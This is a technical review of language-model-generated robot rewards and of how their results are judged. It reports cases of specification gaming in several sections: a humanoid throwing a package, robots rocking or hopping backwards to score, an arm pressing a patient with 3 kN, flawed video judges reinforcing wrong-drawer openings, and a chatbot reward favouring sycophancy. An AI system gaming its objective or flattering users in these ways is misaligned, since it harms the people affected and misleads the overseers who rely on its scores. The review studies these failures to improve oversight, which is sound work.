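REvolve's reward trained the best policy in both environments, which is decent evidence that the search did not just fit the reward to one neighbourhood. In the new landscape, its policy drove for 76% of the full episode on average, compared with about half for the other two policies.

In heavy traffic, all three policies failed quickly. REvolve's policy lasted less than 14% of the episode, while the human finished every time. Yet its fitness score was 0.68, about 91% of the human's 0.75, so a designer who looked only at fitness might conclude that the car was nearly ready for busy streets.

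Hazra and colleagues suggest that the problem is how the policy processes images over time, which sometimes makes it miss oncoming cars. The policy takes in four consecutive camera frames and six readings such as speed and steering angle. They did not test this explanation, but the episode lengths fit it fairly well. Compared with the new landscape, the share of the episode completed fell by a factor of five to seven under all three rewards, as one would expect if the policies shared a weakness.

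Besides poor vision, they could also share a limited set of controls. The policy chooses from 33 steering angles and can turn the throttle on or off, but it has no brake action. A car that can only coast and swerve has few good options when another car pulls out in front of it, however well the reward describes safe driving.

The reward could also be part of the problem. The people who judged the clips during the search watched a car in lighter traffic, so they had less reason to comment on how it behaved around other moving cars. Retraining the policy on the same reward, but giving it the other cars' positions directly, could separate these explanations. If it then drove well, the reward was probably adequate and the problem was vision.

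The test also covered only one task, in two environments. Hazra and colleagues did not repeat it with the humanoid or the robot hand because each of those environments comes in a single version.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

People who write rewards by hand usually adjust them until one particular algorithm learns well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that this overfits the reward to that algorithm, so it may suit others less well. Part of the evidence comes from a controlled study that imitated how experts normally design rewards. According to *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2023 paper, 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report suboptimal ones.

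Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to judge each state and action on its own, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole rollout. The hovering arm from the first section is an example, since its rewards of 1 for being near the cube and 50 for a completed hold look sensible individually. Language models may well make the same mistake, since most of their reward programs are sums of terms that score the current step.

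An automated search is also trial and error, with many more trials. Suppose a search trains policies on 80 programs with algorithm A and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Some of that lead reflects a reward that would help any learner, and some reflects a lucky fit with A. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the programs' scores under A and under another algorithm B, the winner's expected lead under B is:

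$$\text{lead under B} = \rho \times \text{lead under A}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the lead shrinks to 1.2 standard deviations. The program is still well above average, but about nine of the other 79 would probably do better with B. The designer cannot tell which nine without training on them again.

So there is good reason to expect some overfitting, but we don't know how large $\rho$ is in practice. We can't estimate it from the driving experiment, because Hazra and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings in every environment.

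*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Eureka to write rewards for a robot hand that turns an object in its fingers. To save computation, the search trained each policy for only 150 million simulated steps. The researchers then trained new policies on the best reward from each of five language models for 8 billion steps, about 53 times as long. For every model, these policies averaged more rotations per episode than policies trained on a carefully tuned human-written reward (5.1 to 5.3, compared with 4.7), even though the training set-up came from the earlier study that had produced the human-written reward. The language models' rewards evidently also work in training runs much longer than those used in the search, but the experiment used the same learning algorithm throughout.

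In earlier work, however, the preset reward terms in Language to Rewards worked much better with a planner than with reinforcement learning, although the two tests also used different tasks and prompts.

A direct test would train two algorithms on the same set of reward programs and compare how the programs rank under each algorithm. BIRD notes that a strong learner can solve several of its tasks under almost any reasonable reward, so success with a second algorithm on those tasks would do little to distinguish one reasonable reward from another. Tasks on which some sensible-looking programs fail would be more informative.

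### Robot arms and the position of the cube

A simulator provides the exact position of every object, and both the reward program and the policy usually depend on these positions. The reward is no longer needed once training ends, but a policy on a real arm still needs the positions of the objects it handles.

Xie and colleagues ran policies trained with Text2Reward on a real Franka Panda arm, the same model as in the simulator, to pick up a cube and to stack one cube on another. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, marked each cube, and a depth camera measured the distance to the marked points. The system estimated each cube's position and orientation from the resulting incomplete cloud of 3D points. The transfer also needed some calibration and random noise, which prepares a policy for imperfect measurements.

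The policies worked on both tasks. Xie and colleagues present key frames and videos but no success rate, so the test shows that such a transfer is possible but not how often it succeeds.

Srivastava and colleagues do report success rates for ROSETTA on a physical arm. They used four sequences of two comments each, asking for arrangements of three coloured cubes, such as a different stacking order. The policies succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first comment and 80.0% after the second. This is weak evidence of improvement, since ten attempts with each of four policies would give these percentages. If so, the difference is between 29 and 32 successes out of 40.

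The researchers observed no loss of performance between the simulator and the robot. On their project page, they add the condition that the robot must have a correct description of the scene. FoundationPose, a program that tracks an object's position and orientation from a single colour image, provided that description. The policy also had an easier task than Text2Reward's because it chose among ready-made skills that handled the detailed motion. Differences between simulated and real physics matter much less to a policy that only decides which cube to pick up next.

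As in simulation, these success rates measure only the program's own goal.

### Legged robots and randomised physics

A walking robot can measure its own joints well, so finding objects is less of a problem, but friction, weight and motor behaviour in the simulator never quite match those of the real machine. To deal with this, designers commonly use domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy of the robot slightly different physics. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows.

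In 2024, the Eureka team extended their method to real robots with a follow-up called DrEureka. Hazra and colleagues cite its success at a balancing task on a real four-legged robot as a sign that REvolve's rewards could also work on real robots.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested a trotting policy on a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. Their system, ROOT, revises reward programs using a model's descriptions of videos. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, and the two pairs alternate. The researchers trained the policy in simulation with several measures to help it transfer:

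- They varied the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2.
- They varied the mass of the robot's body, from 1 kg lighter to 3 kg heavier than normal.
- They limited how much torque the simulated motors could produce at high speed, and added a delay before each action took effect.
- They restricted the policy's inputs to 45 numbers that the real robot can measure or already has, such as its joint angles and its previous action.

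The policy ran on the real robot without further training. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared it with Unitree's own controller, which plans using a model of the robot, and with a policy trained on a hand-written reward. They tested each controller on seven or eight straight-line walks.

ROOT's policy kept the diagonal pattern on the real robot. It had the steadiest rhythm of the three and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. The feet landed more gently and the joints moved less abruptly than with Unitree's controller. But Unitree's controller came closer to moving the diagonal legs at the same moment, which defines a trot.

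These results are good evidence that a gait described in words can transfer to a real robot, but weaker evidence that the generated reward explains the success. Unitree's controller does not learn from a reward, so only the comparison with the other learned policy can isolate the reward's effect, and only if the rest of the training was the same. All the trials also used a single ROOT policy for a single gait. Another policy trained on the same reward might walk differently, and we could not find this out by running the first policy seven or eight more times.

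### A robot hand that works by touch

Text2Touch compares rewards on hardware more cleanly. A four-fingered Allegro Hand had to keep an object suspended in its fingers while turning it around a chosen axis, with the palm facing up or down. Each fingertip had a soft sensor that used a small camera to detect contact.

Eureka's method did not work unchanged in this environment. The simulator exposed more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples. With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models that Field and colleagues tried wrote a reward that could train the hand to complete the task. One reason was that Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success to the generated reward. If the generated terms add up to hundreds per step, for example, a bonus of 1 is too small to matter.

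Field and colleagues therefore let the language model scale both the success bonus and a penalty for ending the episode early, and they listed every variable and its type in the prompt. With both changes, rewards from all five models could train a working policy. GPT-4o was the most reliable, with a solve rate of 84%, while the other four ranged from 10% to 31%. So a method that writes good rewards for one set of environments may need new prompting for another, whether or not any single reward can be reused.

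Moving the policy to the real hand took two stages of training. First, a "teacher" policy trained on the reward, using information available only in the simulator, such as the object's exact position and speed. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only the hand's joint and touch readings. The student ran on the robot, and the reward program influenced it only through the teacher's actions.

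The researchers used the same two-stage procedure for the human-written reward and the rewards from three language models, changing only the reward. The hardware trials covered all 60 combinations of ten household objects, three axes and two palm directions. Each episode lasted at most 30 seconds.

| Source of the reward | Rotations, best teacher in simulation | Rotations, student in simulation, unfamiliar shapes | Rotations, real hand | Seconds before failure, real hand |
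|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.92 | 2.44 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 2.62 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 2.68 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 2.47 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

All three generated rewards beat the human-written one on the real hand, and the best led to 38% more rotation. Only the reward changed, so this comparison is the strongest evidence among these robot tests that a generated reward can itself improve behaviour on hardware.

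However, almost all of the DeepSeek policy's advantage in the average comes from two of the six combinations of axis and palm direction. Over the other four, it averaged 0.99 rotations and the human-written reward's policy averaged 0.97. None of the three generated rewards beat the human-written one on the y axis with the palm up. The GPT-4o policy did better than the human-written reward's policy on three combinations and worse on the other three.

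Simulation results also poorly predicted which reward would do best on the robot. DeepSeek's reward scored lowest of the three generated rewards in simulation but highest on the real hand. The policies trained with the generated rewards dropped objects sooner than the human-written reward's policy in simulation, but held on to them longer in reality.

Field and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. The generated rewards produced faster motions, which made the policies sensitive to small changes in contact. In simulation, this sensitivity sometimes caused failures because the simulator treats fingertips as rigid, which makes contact signals abrupt. Real fingertips are soft and their signals change smoothly, which may have let the same policies detect a slip early and adjust their grip. If so, the generated rewards succeeded on hardware partly because fast motions happened to suit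 a soft sensor, which the designer could not have predicted from the reward code or the simulated scores.

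## High scores with unwanted behaviour

A policy can meet every measured requirement of a task and still behave in a way its designer would reject. Suppose the arm lifts the cube and holds it at the marker in every test, but swings its elbow through the place where a person would stand. The request specified where the cube should go but not how the arm should get there. The language model therefore wrote no reward term for the elbow, and the benchmark counts only two-second holds. Another round of revision would not help, because the swinging elbow does not lower any number the search uses.

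Researchers call this specification gaming because the agent satisfies the goal as written in a way the designer did not intend. In the package task from Lee and colleagues, the instruction also required the humanoid to stay in contact with the package, but a policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target. The benchmark checks only whether the package arrives.

### How two people rated the videos

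*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of how well benchmark scores match human judgment. Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips, each showing one rollout of a policy from one of the compared methods. They could not see which method had produced a clip. They scored each clip from 1 to 5 for completion, meaning whether the robot achieved the task. Except on the MuJoCo tasks, they also scored naturalness, meaning whether the robot did it the way they expected.

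The two raters seem to have agreed more on whether the robot completed a task than on how naturally it moved. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion (95% range roughly 0.6 to 0.9) and 0.54 for naturalness (roughly 0.1 to 0.8). The ranges are wide because both raters scored only 24 of the clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, so the evidence is thin. The raters also gave identical scores more often for naturalness (53% of the time) than for completion (42%).

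The next table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores. Both averages run from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation of score with completion | Correlation of score with naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
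| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | – |
| All | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Across all the clips, the average score and the average rating are almost identical because two opposite errors offset each other. People rated the Assistax care tasks higher than the benchmark did, because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. They rated the HumanoidBench tasks much lower than the benchmark did, because its reward counts upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking. A low correlation can therefore mean that the video misled people or that the reward left out something they could see.

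HumanoidBench has no naturalness correlation because its naturalness ratings barely varied. Raters gave the lowest possible rating in 70 of 73 cases and marked all 73 as high-confidence. Elsewhere, completion and naturalness ratings had a correlation of 0.83, so raters who thought the robot had failed usually called its behaviour unnatural too. Still, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

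### Hopping, rocking and pressing too hard

Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. These policies made the robot flail frantically on the walking and crawling tasks. To check whether the problem was specific to reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that earned a similar reward. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place.

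The walking reward has the same speed factor, $(5m+1)/6$, as the reference reward set against GPT-5's walking program earlier, which suggests how rocking can score so well. The speed $m$ cannot fall below 0, so moving backwards costs no more than standing still. With perfect posture, a robot that rocks forward at 1 metre per second half the time and backward the other half averages:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.58$$

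Over 1,000 steps this gives a return of about 583. The rating study treated 700 as a full score, so a robot that went nowhere could score 83%. Measuring average forward speed would identify the rocking robot, but not the one hopping backwards.

In the third case, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. The researchers cite an international safety standard for robots to show that this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences, which could have revealed the problem but was not the one in use.

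The study is too small to show how common such behaviour is. Both raters are authors who knew its purpose, all the HumanoidBench clips come from two tasks, and the researchers chose clips to cover a wide range of scores. The force measurement and the scripted policies' rewards are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the raters. But the scripted policies show only that the reward permits such behaviour, not that a search would find it.

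The researchers suspect that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not test this, but the worry is reasonable because a stronger search is also better at finding loopholes.

### Searching for a gait

Sadikoglu and colleagues designed ROOT for requests in which the manner of moving is the whole point, such as trotting or crawling sideways like a crab. They define a reward's behavioural gap as:

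$$\Delta_H(r;T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d_H(\tau, T)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout of the policy trained on reward $r$, and $d_H$ is how far that rollout is from what the person meant by task $T$. Nobody can write $d_H$ as a formula, so during the search a vision-language judge stands in for the person:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 expands the request into a list of relevant physical signals and likely failures, then writes a first set of reward programs.
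2. The system trains a new policy on each program. Gemini 3.1 Pro watches the rollout from several angles and describes how it differs from the request.
3. The system stores the program, the policy, the training statistics and the description in a tree, under the program that it revised. Failed attempts stay in the tree too.
4. Claude plans the next revision in three roles. A proposer picks an earlier program and suggests a change. A critic has to name at least one experiment that the proposer overlooked and one weakness in the plan. A strategist then turns the debate into specific formulas and weights.
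5. When the budget runs out, the system returns the policy whose stored description best matches the request.

RF-Agent also keeps its programs in a tree, but it chooses branches largely by benchmark score. ROOT can use its written records to keep a program that would be rejected on score alone. For example, if a robot dog moves its legs in a good rhythm but barely advances, ROOT's prompts classify this as a partial success worth returning to.

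The researchers compared ROOT with five methods: Eureka, Text2Reward, Language to Rewards, CARD and LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between rollouts. For the gaits, the movement score below is a percentage calculated from simulator data such as foot contacts. For the two running tasks, it is speed multiplied by survival. The judges' rating is the average score, from 1 to 5, given by three other vision-language models.

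| Task | Movement score, ROOT | Movement score, best other method | Judges' rating, ROOT | Judges' rating, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog trots | 86.8 | 79.6 (Eureka) | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Robot dog paces | 78.4 | 77.5 (Text2Reward) | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Robot dog canters | 70.5 | 70.8 (LAPP) | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| "Ant" crawls like a crab | 47.7 | 65.2 (Text2Reward) | 4.44 | 3.67 |
| "Ant" creeps like a spider | 35.5 | 54.4 (LAPP) | 3.89 | 3.89 |
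| Hopper runs | 1.82 | 1.71 (CARD) | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| HalfCheetah runs | 6.99 | 7.08 (Text2Reward) | 4.33 | 4.33 |

ROOT had the highest movement score on three of the seven tasks and the highest rating, without a tie, on two. It was also the most consistent method, coming first or second on every movement score, while each of the others did badly on at least one. Its average rating was 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the next best method. But the repeats are three test runs of one chosen policy per task, not new searches, so small leads such as the one on pacing could easily be luck.

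People also compared videos of the crab, spider and canter gaits. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of comparisons. A share of 51% is practically an even split, and it would take about 60 votes to distinguish even 63% from an even split. ROOT was compared with a mix of all the other methods, including policies with movement scores below 2% on the crab and canter tasks. I would expect a reliably better method to win more often against such weak competition.

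Sadikoglu and colleagues tested the system on the same three tasks with parts removed. Without the stored history, the average movement score fell from 51% to 11%. When they also removed the video descriptions, it fell to 2%. They did not remove the descriptions alone, so how much video feedback contributes to the full system is unknown.

The judges' ratings also need some caution. Language to Rewards had the second-highest average rating, and its trot received 4.61, almost the same as ROOT's, but its movement score was only 9.8%. LAPP's trot received 3.94 with a movement score of zero. The way the movement score is calculated may partly explain this mismatch. For trotting and pacing, it multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a robot with a perfect trot at the wrong speed could score close to zero. Even so, a designer who looked only at the ratings would not know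 that anything was wrong.

### What a camera cannot show

Force is the clearest example of something missing from a video. A cabinet door and a fridge door can swing open along the same path although one needs a much harder pull. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested whether 13 image, video and robot models represent this difference. They trained a small readout on each model's internal features to predict the force a sensor measured. Most readouts could predict when contact happened but not how hard it was. The best one explained at most 17% of the variation in force, and on one of the two datasets, most were less accurate than always guessing the average.

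Further training on robot data did not reliably help, but training one model directly on force measurements helped it track changes in force better. Video evidently contains some information about force that general-purpose training does not extract. These tests measured internal features, not a judge's answers, but a judge built on similar features would probably struggle to tell a gentle scratch from a painful one.

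Models estimate speed poorly from video, although it is visible in principle. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could estimate the size, speed or acceleration of objects in videos, given one true measurement for scale. Each answer's score is the percentage of ten error limits, from 90% down to 5%, that it meets. An estimate of 1.35 metres per second for a true speed of 1 metre per second meets six of them and scores 60. The best model averaged 53.1 and people averaged 55.6, which corresponds to typical errors of very roughly 40%. A person watching the video would therefore be little better than the best model at checking exact speed.

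Newer models still have this problem. *SceneRuler* (2026) reports a score of 52.1 for the open model Qwen3.5-27B on part of the same test. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), models sorted the speed of vehicles in driving videos into three classes. The best score for other vehicles was 43.3%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, and extra frames did not systematically improve the results.

Judges also make mistakes about things that the camera shows clearly. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer.

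### How a judge's errors reach the policy

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, showed that training on a reward with such errors can reinforce unwanted behaviour. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera frames whether the robot has succeeded. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

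The cause is that Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.64 for successes. The average over all rollouts was 0.32. If training maximises reward while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting behaviour, the best policy makes each rollout $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

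Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. At the start, 17% of rollouts were successes, 14% were wrong-drawer failures and 69% were other, more obvious failures, which had an average score of about 0.18. If we simplify by giving every rollout the average score for its type and set $\beta = 1$, successes rise to 23% and wrong-drawer failures to 18%, while other failures fall to 58%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though the judge scores successes slightly higher.

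The usual checks don't reveal this problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but mostly because most failures were obvious. A success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The rising success rate also hid the problem. The effect also appeared on a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion.

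Robometer's score was itself the reward, whereas the judges in RDA and ROOT only choose between reward programs and comment on the results. This puts less optimization pressure on the judges' errors, because a search compares dozens of policies instead of training on thousands of scored rollouts. But the errors can still accumulate. In BIRD, the judge received 20 frames from each rollout, or one every 50 steps for a rollout of 1,000 steps. If the arm strikes the table for ten steps, there is about an 80% chance that no frame shows it. A program that allows such strikes can then win the round and become the starting point for the next eight programs, without a comment about the strikes to prompt a correction.

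BIRD's judge, Claude Opus 5, was also least accurate on the best policies. Its completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on high-scoring clips, nearly twice its error on the others. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 at every score level. Some of the judge's disagreement may be justified, since HumanoidBench often gave high scores to bad walking, but the same applies to the human raters' disagreement. If the pattern holds, the judge's rankings become less useful just as a search starts to produce good policies.

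Some problems came from the judge's inputs. The judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this only when people looked at the videos, and they then rendered the clips again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. The researchers conclude that current models should not be the only oversight of a system that improves itself, because the same judge may be unable to detect the errors it introduces. They recommend checking systematically whether a judge can observe the outcomes that matter and whether its ratings track the intended goal.

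### Giving the judge measurements

A simulator already records every force and speed, so the judge can use these measurements instead of estimating them from video, and some systems do this to some degree. In Lee and colleagues' package task, the judge cited logged contact values of 0.14 and 0.25 to support its criticism of the robot's weak hand contact. ROOT's prompts instruct the language model to trust measurements when they conflict with a video description. Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* pairs a video judge with a second judge written as code. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata, 2025) gives a model the robot's joint and gripper readings to improve its descriptions of robot tasks.

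Some evidence suggests that measurements help. GPT-4.1 agreed with people more often in Gran Turismo when it had driving data as well as video. In a single worked example from *Quantitative Motion Memory* (2026), a model had to find the fastest wrist movement among six videos and then answer two follow-up questions. With measured motion, it got all three parts right in seven of eight settings, while an agent that watched the videos did so in three.

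The best evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, because they trained policies on the corrected reward. After each rollout, they used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then rendered the frames again for Robometer. In the new frames, an arm that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have done nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true completion signal. A cruder rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful rollouts also nudged the other drawers.

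However, a model may be given a number and not use it properly. Li and colleagues multiplied the true measurement in their prompts by factors from 0.001 to 700, which should have changed the answers in proportion. GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 15.4 because the models mostly kept giving answers typical of the real world. This is a harsh test, since the altered numbers contradicted the video and the task required a calculation. Reading a force from a log is easier, and these models are a year old.

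The harder problem is choosing which measurements to provide. The judges who rated Language to Rewards' trot highly had simulator data on matters such as falls, but not on the timing of the feet. A designer who knows that foot timing matters can write it directly into the reward or the benchmark. But a judge with the full record might notice a force of 3 kN that nobody had thought to limit, which would be an advantage over a fixed score.

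BIRD's ERA-U, whose judge also sees the simulator's state, comes closest to testing this. However, BIRD did not separately test the effect of showing the judge the state, and no method it rated, including ERA-U, was consistently both successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench. ERA-U's judge also rates only completion, so a robot that reaches its target speed by hopping backwards should lose no marks, even if the judge reads the data perfectly.

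## What a person can check by reading the reward

A person can check the reward program for faults before any agent trains on it, and reading it may take only a few minutes.

The main argument for using reward programs for oversight is that people can read them. A trained policy is a neural network that nobody can read, but the reward program used to train it is ordinary code. That code defines the reward for every state the agent could reach, whereas a video shows only a few seconds of one rollout. A person who reads the code also doesn't depend on a vision-language judge, whose errors can build up over a search. But this helps only if people can tell from the code what an agent will do, and the evidence on that is thin and fairly discouraging.

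### What readable code makes possible

With the cube program, an overseer can do several things before training starts:

- See which variables count. The inputs are the positions of the gripper, cube and marker, and whether the gripper holds the cube. Nothing else can change the reward.
- Find missing terms. The elbow's position is not an input, so the program cannot discourage an elbow that swings through the place where a person stands.
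- Compare two versions line by line. If a revision changes the hold term from 5 to 2, a standard comparison tool highlights that line.
- Remove or reweight one term and leave the rest alone.
- Run the function on any state, including one that no rollout has reached, such as a cube far above the marker.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* adds a check for overlapping terms. A driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, which makes the real size of the penalty hard to judge.

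Generated programs contain faults that these checks can catch. One of GRACE's early programs for grid-world tasks gave yellow the colour code 3, which belongs to purple. A later version used 4 instead.

Sapora and colleagues also print GRACE's reward program for setting a timer on a phone. It finds the requested time by looking for digits before the words "hour", "minute" and "second". A request for half an hour contains no digits, so the program defaults to one minute and gives the full reward for a one-minute timer. It also reads "an hour and 20 minutes" as 20 minutes. GRACE's programs separated the demonstrations from the negative examples perfectly, so that test did not reveal the problem. Anyone who reads these lines can confirm it by running the function on the two requests.

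### Neural reward models and named concepts

A person can also run a neural reward model on chosen states, but reading its weights gives them little idea which states to choose. Someone who reads the timer program can see that it searches for digits, and so might think to try a request without any.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried to audit learned rewards with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They found that the networks often calculated reward in surprising ways that relied on incidental features of the environment. The methods also tended to highlight irrelevant changes in reward, so they could mislead an auditor. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) compares a rollout with an altered version of it. These comparisons were informative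 but did not give a perfect understanding of the reward, and the researchers left testing with human users to future work.

Some learned rewards are partly readable because they consist of named concepts. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built one for chatbots with ten concepts, such as correctness and safety:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

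Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ is the chatbot's response, $c_k$ is the response's score on concept $k$, and $w_k$ is that concept's weight for this prompt. A reader can see, for example, that a response lost mainly because it scored badly on correctness. But the model learns both the scores and the weights, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for the concepts, so the reader can't tell whether each score measures what it is supposed to measure.

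In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing the weights on named criteria changes behaviour as intended. They drew 329 criteria from Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave and used 89 in their experiments. Language models scored chatbot responses on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. When the researchers shifted weight from liberal to conservative argumentation, the three chatbots they trained became more conservative, even on topics left out of training. The shift had little effect on how harmful their responses were.

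The researchers also found that the fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user expressed. After they changed the reward to penalise sycophancy, users' opinions swayed the trained chatbots much less. With an ordinary reward model, an auditor would have had to suspect sycophancy before designing a test for it.

This is good evidence that named weights can be useful controls, but each chatbot only learned to imitate the highest-scoring responses from a fixed set, which left little room to exploit flaws in the scores. Reinforcement learning searches much harder for high-scoring behaviour, and a small change to one weight can make a completely different behaviour score highest.

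### An audit of the cube program

Suppose the cube simulator runs five steps per second, so a two-second hold takes 10 steps. A rollout lasts 100 steps but ends early if the arm completes the hold. Without discounting, a successful rollout earns:

| Steps | What the arm does | Average reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Reaches for the cube | 0.5 | 10 |
| 21–30 | Lifts the cube | 2 | 20 |
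| 31–40 | Holds the cube at the marker | 8 | 80 |

A successful run earns 110 in total. An arm that reaches the cube and then hovers there without gripping it earns less, as it should, with 10 for reaching and 1 for each of the remaining 80 steps, or 90 in all.

Now suppose a revision cuts the hold term from 5 to 2. Each step at the marker then earns 5, so success earns $10 + 20 + 50 = 80$ and hovering wins. With a hold term of $w$, success earns:

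$$10 + 20 + 10(3 + w) = 60 + 10w$$

This is more than 90 only if $w$ is greater than 3.

Someone reading the reward program quickly would probably miss the problem, because every term rewards something the designer wants and a step at the marker earns five times as much as a step of hovering. But hovering earns more in total, since it lasts 80 steps and the hold lasts only 10. These lengths depend on the rule that ends the rollout, which is part of the environment and does not appear in the reward program.

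The original hold term of 5 isn't safe either. If the arm lifts the cube to the marker's height but stops 3 cm to one side, it never completes the hold, so it earns 3 per step until step 100.

| Behaviour | Ends on success, hold term 5 | Ends on success, hold term 2 | Always 100 steps, hold term 5 | Always 100 steps, hold term 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the cube at the marker from step 31 | 110 | 80 | 590 | 380 |
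| Hovers at the cube | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Stops 3 cm from the marker | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |

An auditor who compared only success and hovering would have approved the original program, although stopping short earns more than twice as much as success. A bonus for completing the hold would not fix this, because the arm could wait beside the marker until step 90, then complete the hold and collect the same bonus on top of the reward for waiting. The simplest repair is to let every rollout run for 100 steps. Holding the cube then earns more than hovering or stopping short, even with a hold term of 2.

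Similar arithmetic exposes faults in rewards that experts wrote. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calculated the returns of two imagined cases under nine driving rewards from the research literature. In one case the car stays parked, and in the other it drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

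The other two failed a finer test, which asks how much risk a reward accepts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with returns of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is right. But if a drive succeeds with probability $p$, driving beats staying parked whenever:

$$10p - 50(1-p) > 0$$

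The reward favours driving when $p$, the probability of finishing a trip without a crash, is above 5/6, so it does so even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. By the same kind of calculation, all nine published rewards, including one for a racing game, would favour driving even with crashes more frequent than the estimated rate for drunk teenage drivers. The designers evidently didn't notice this, although all of these rewards were readable formulas.

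### Short code and reusable code

Field and colleagues measured the code of the best reward from each of five language models and compared it with the human-written reward for turning objects in a robot hand.

| Measure | Human-written reward | Generated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Variables used | 66 | 5–12 |
| Lines of code | 111 | 24–43 |
| Halstead volume | 2,576 | 211–994 |

Halstead volume estimates how much information a program contains:

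$$V = N \log_2 n$$

$N$ is the total number of operators and operands, and $n$ is the number of different ones. For example, `return reach + lift + hold` has $N = 6$ but $n = 5$ because the plus sign appears twice, so its volume is $6\log_2 5 \approx 14$.

A shorter program is quicker to read, and the human-written reward spread similar ideas over overlapping terms. But these counts are only a proxy for understanding. For example, cutting the cube program's hold term from 5 to 2 reverses which behaviour scores higher but changes none of the three measures. Field and colleagues conclude that the generated rewards are more interpretable, but they did not test whether readers understand them better.

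The generated rewards were shorter than the human-written one, but their correlation with it was only 0.30 to 0.47, so a person who replaced the long reward with a short one would also change what the agent learns to do.

GRACE's program for the one-legged hopper has only 36 lines, but it is hard to read because it refers to the robot's measurements by number, such as `state[0]` and `state[5]`. In the standard hopper environment, `state[5]` is the forward speed, though a reader could not learn that from the program.

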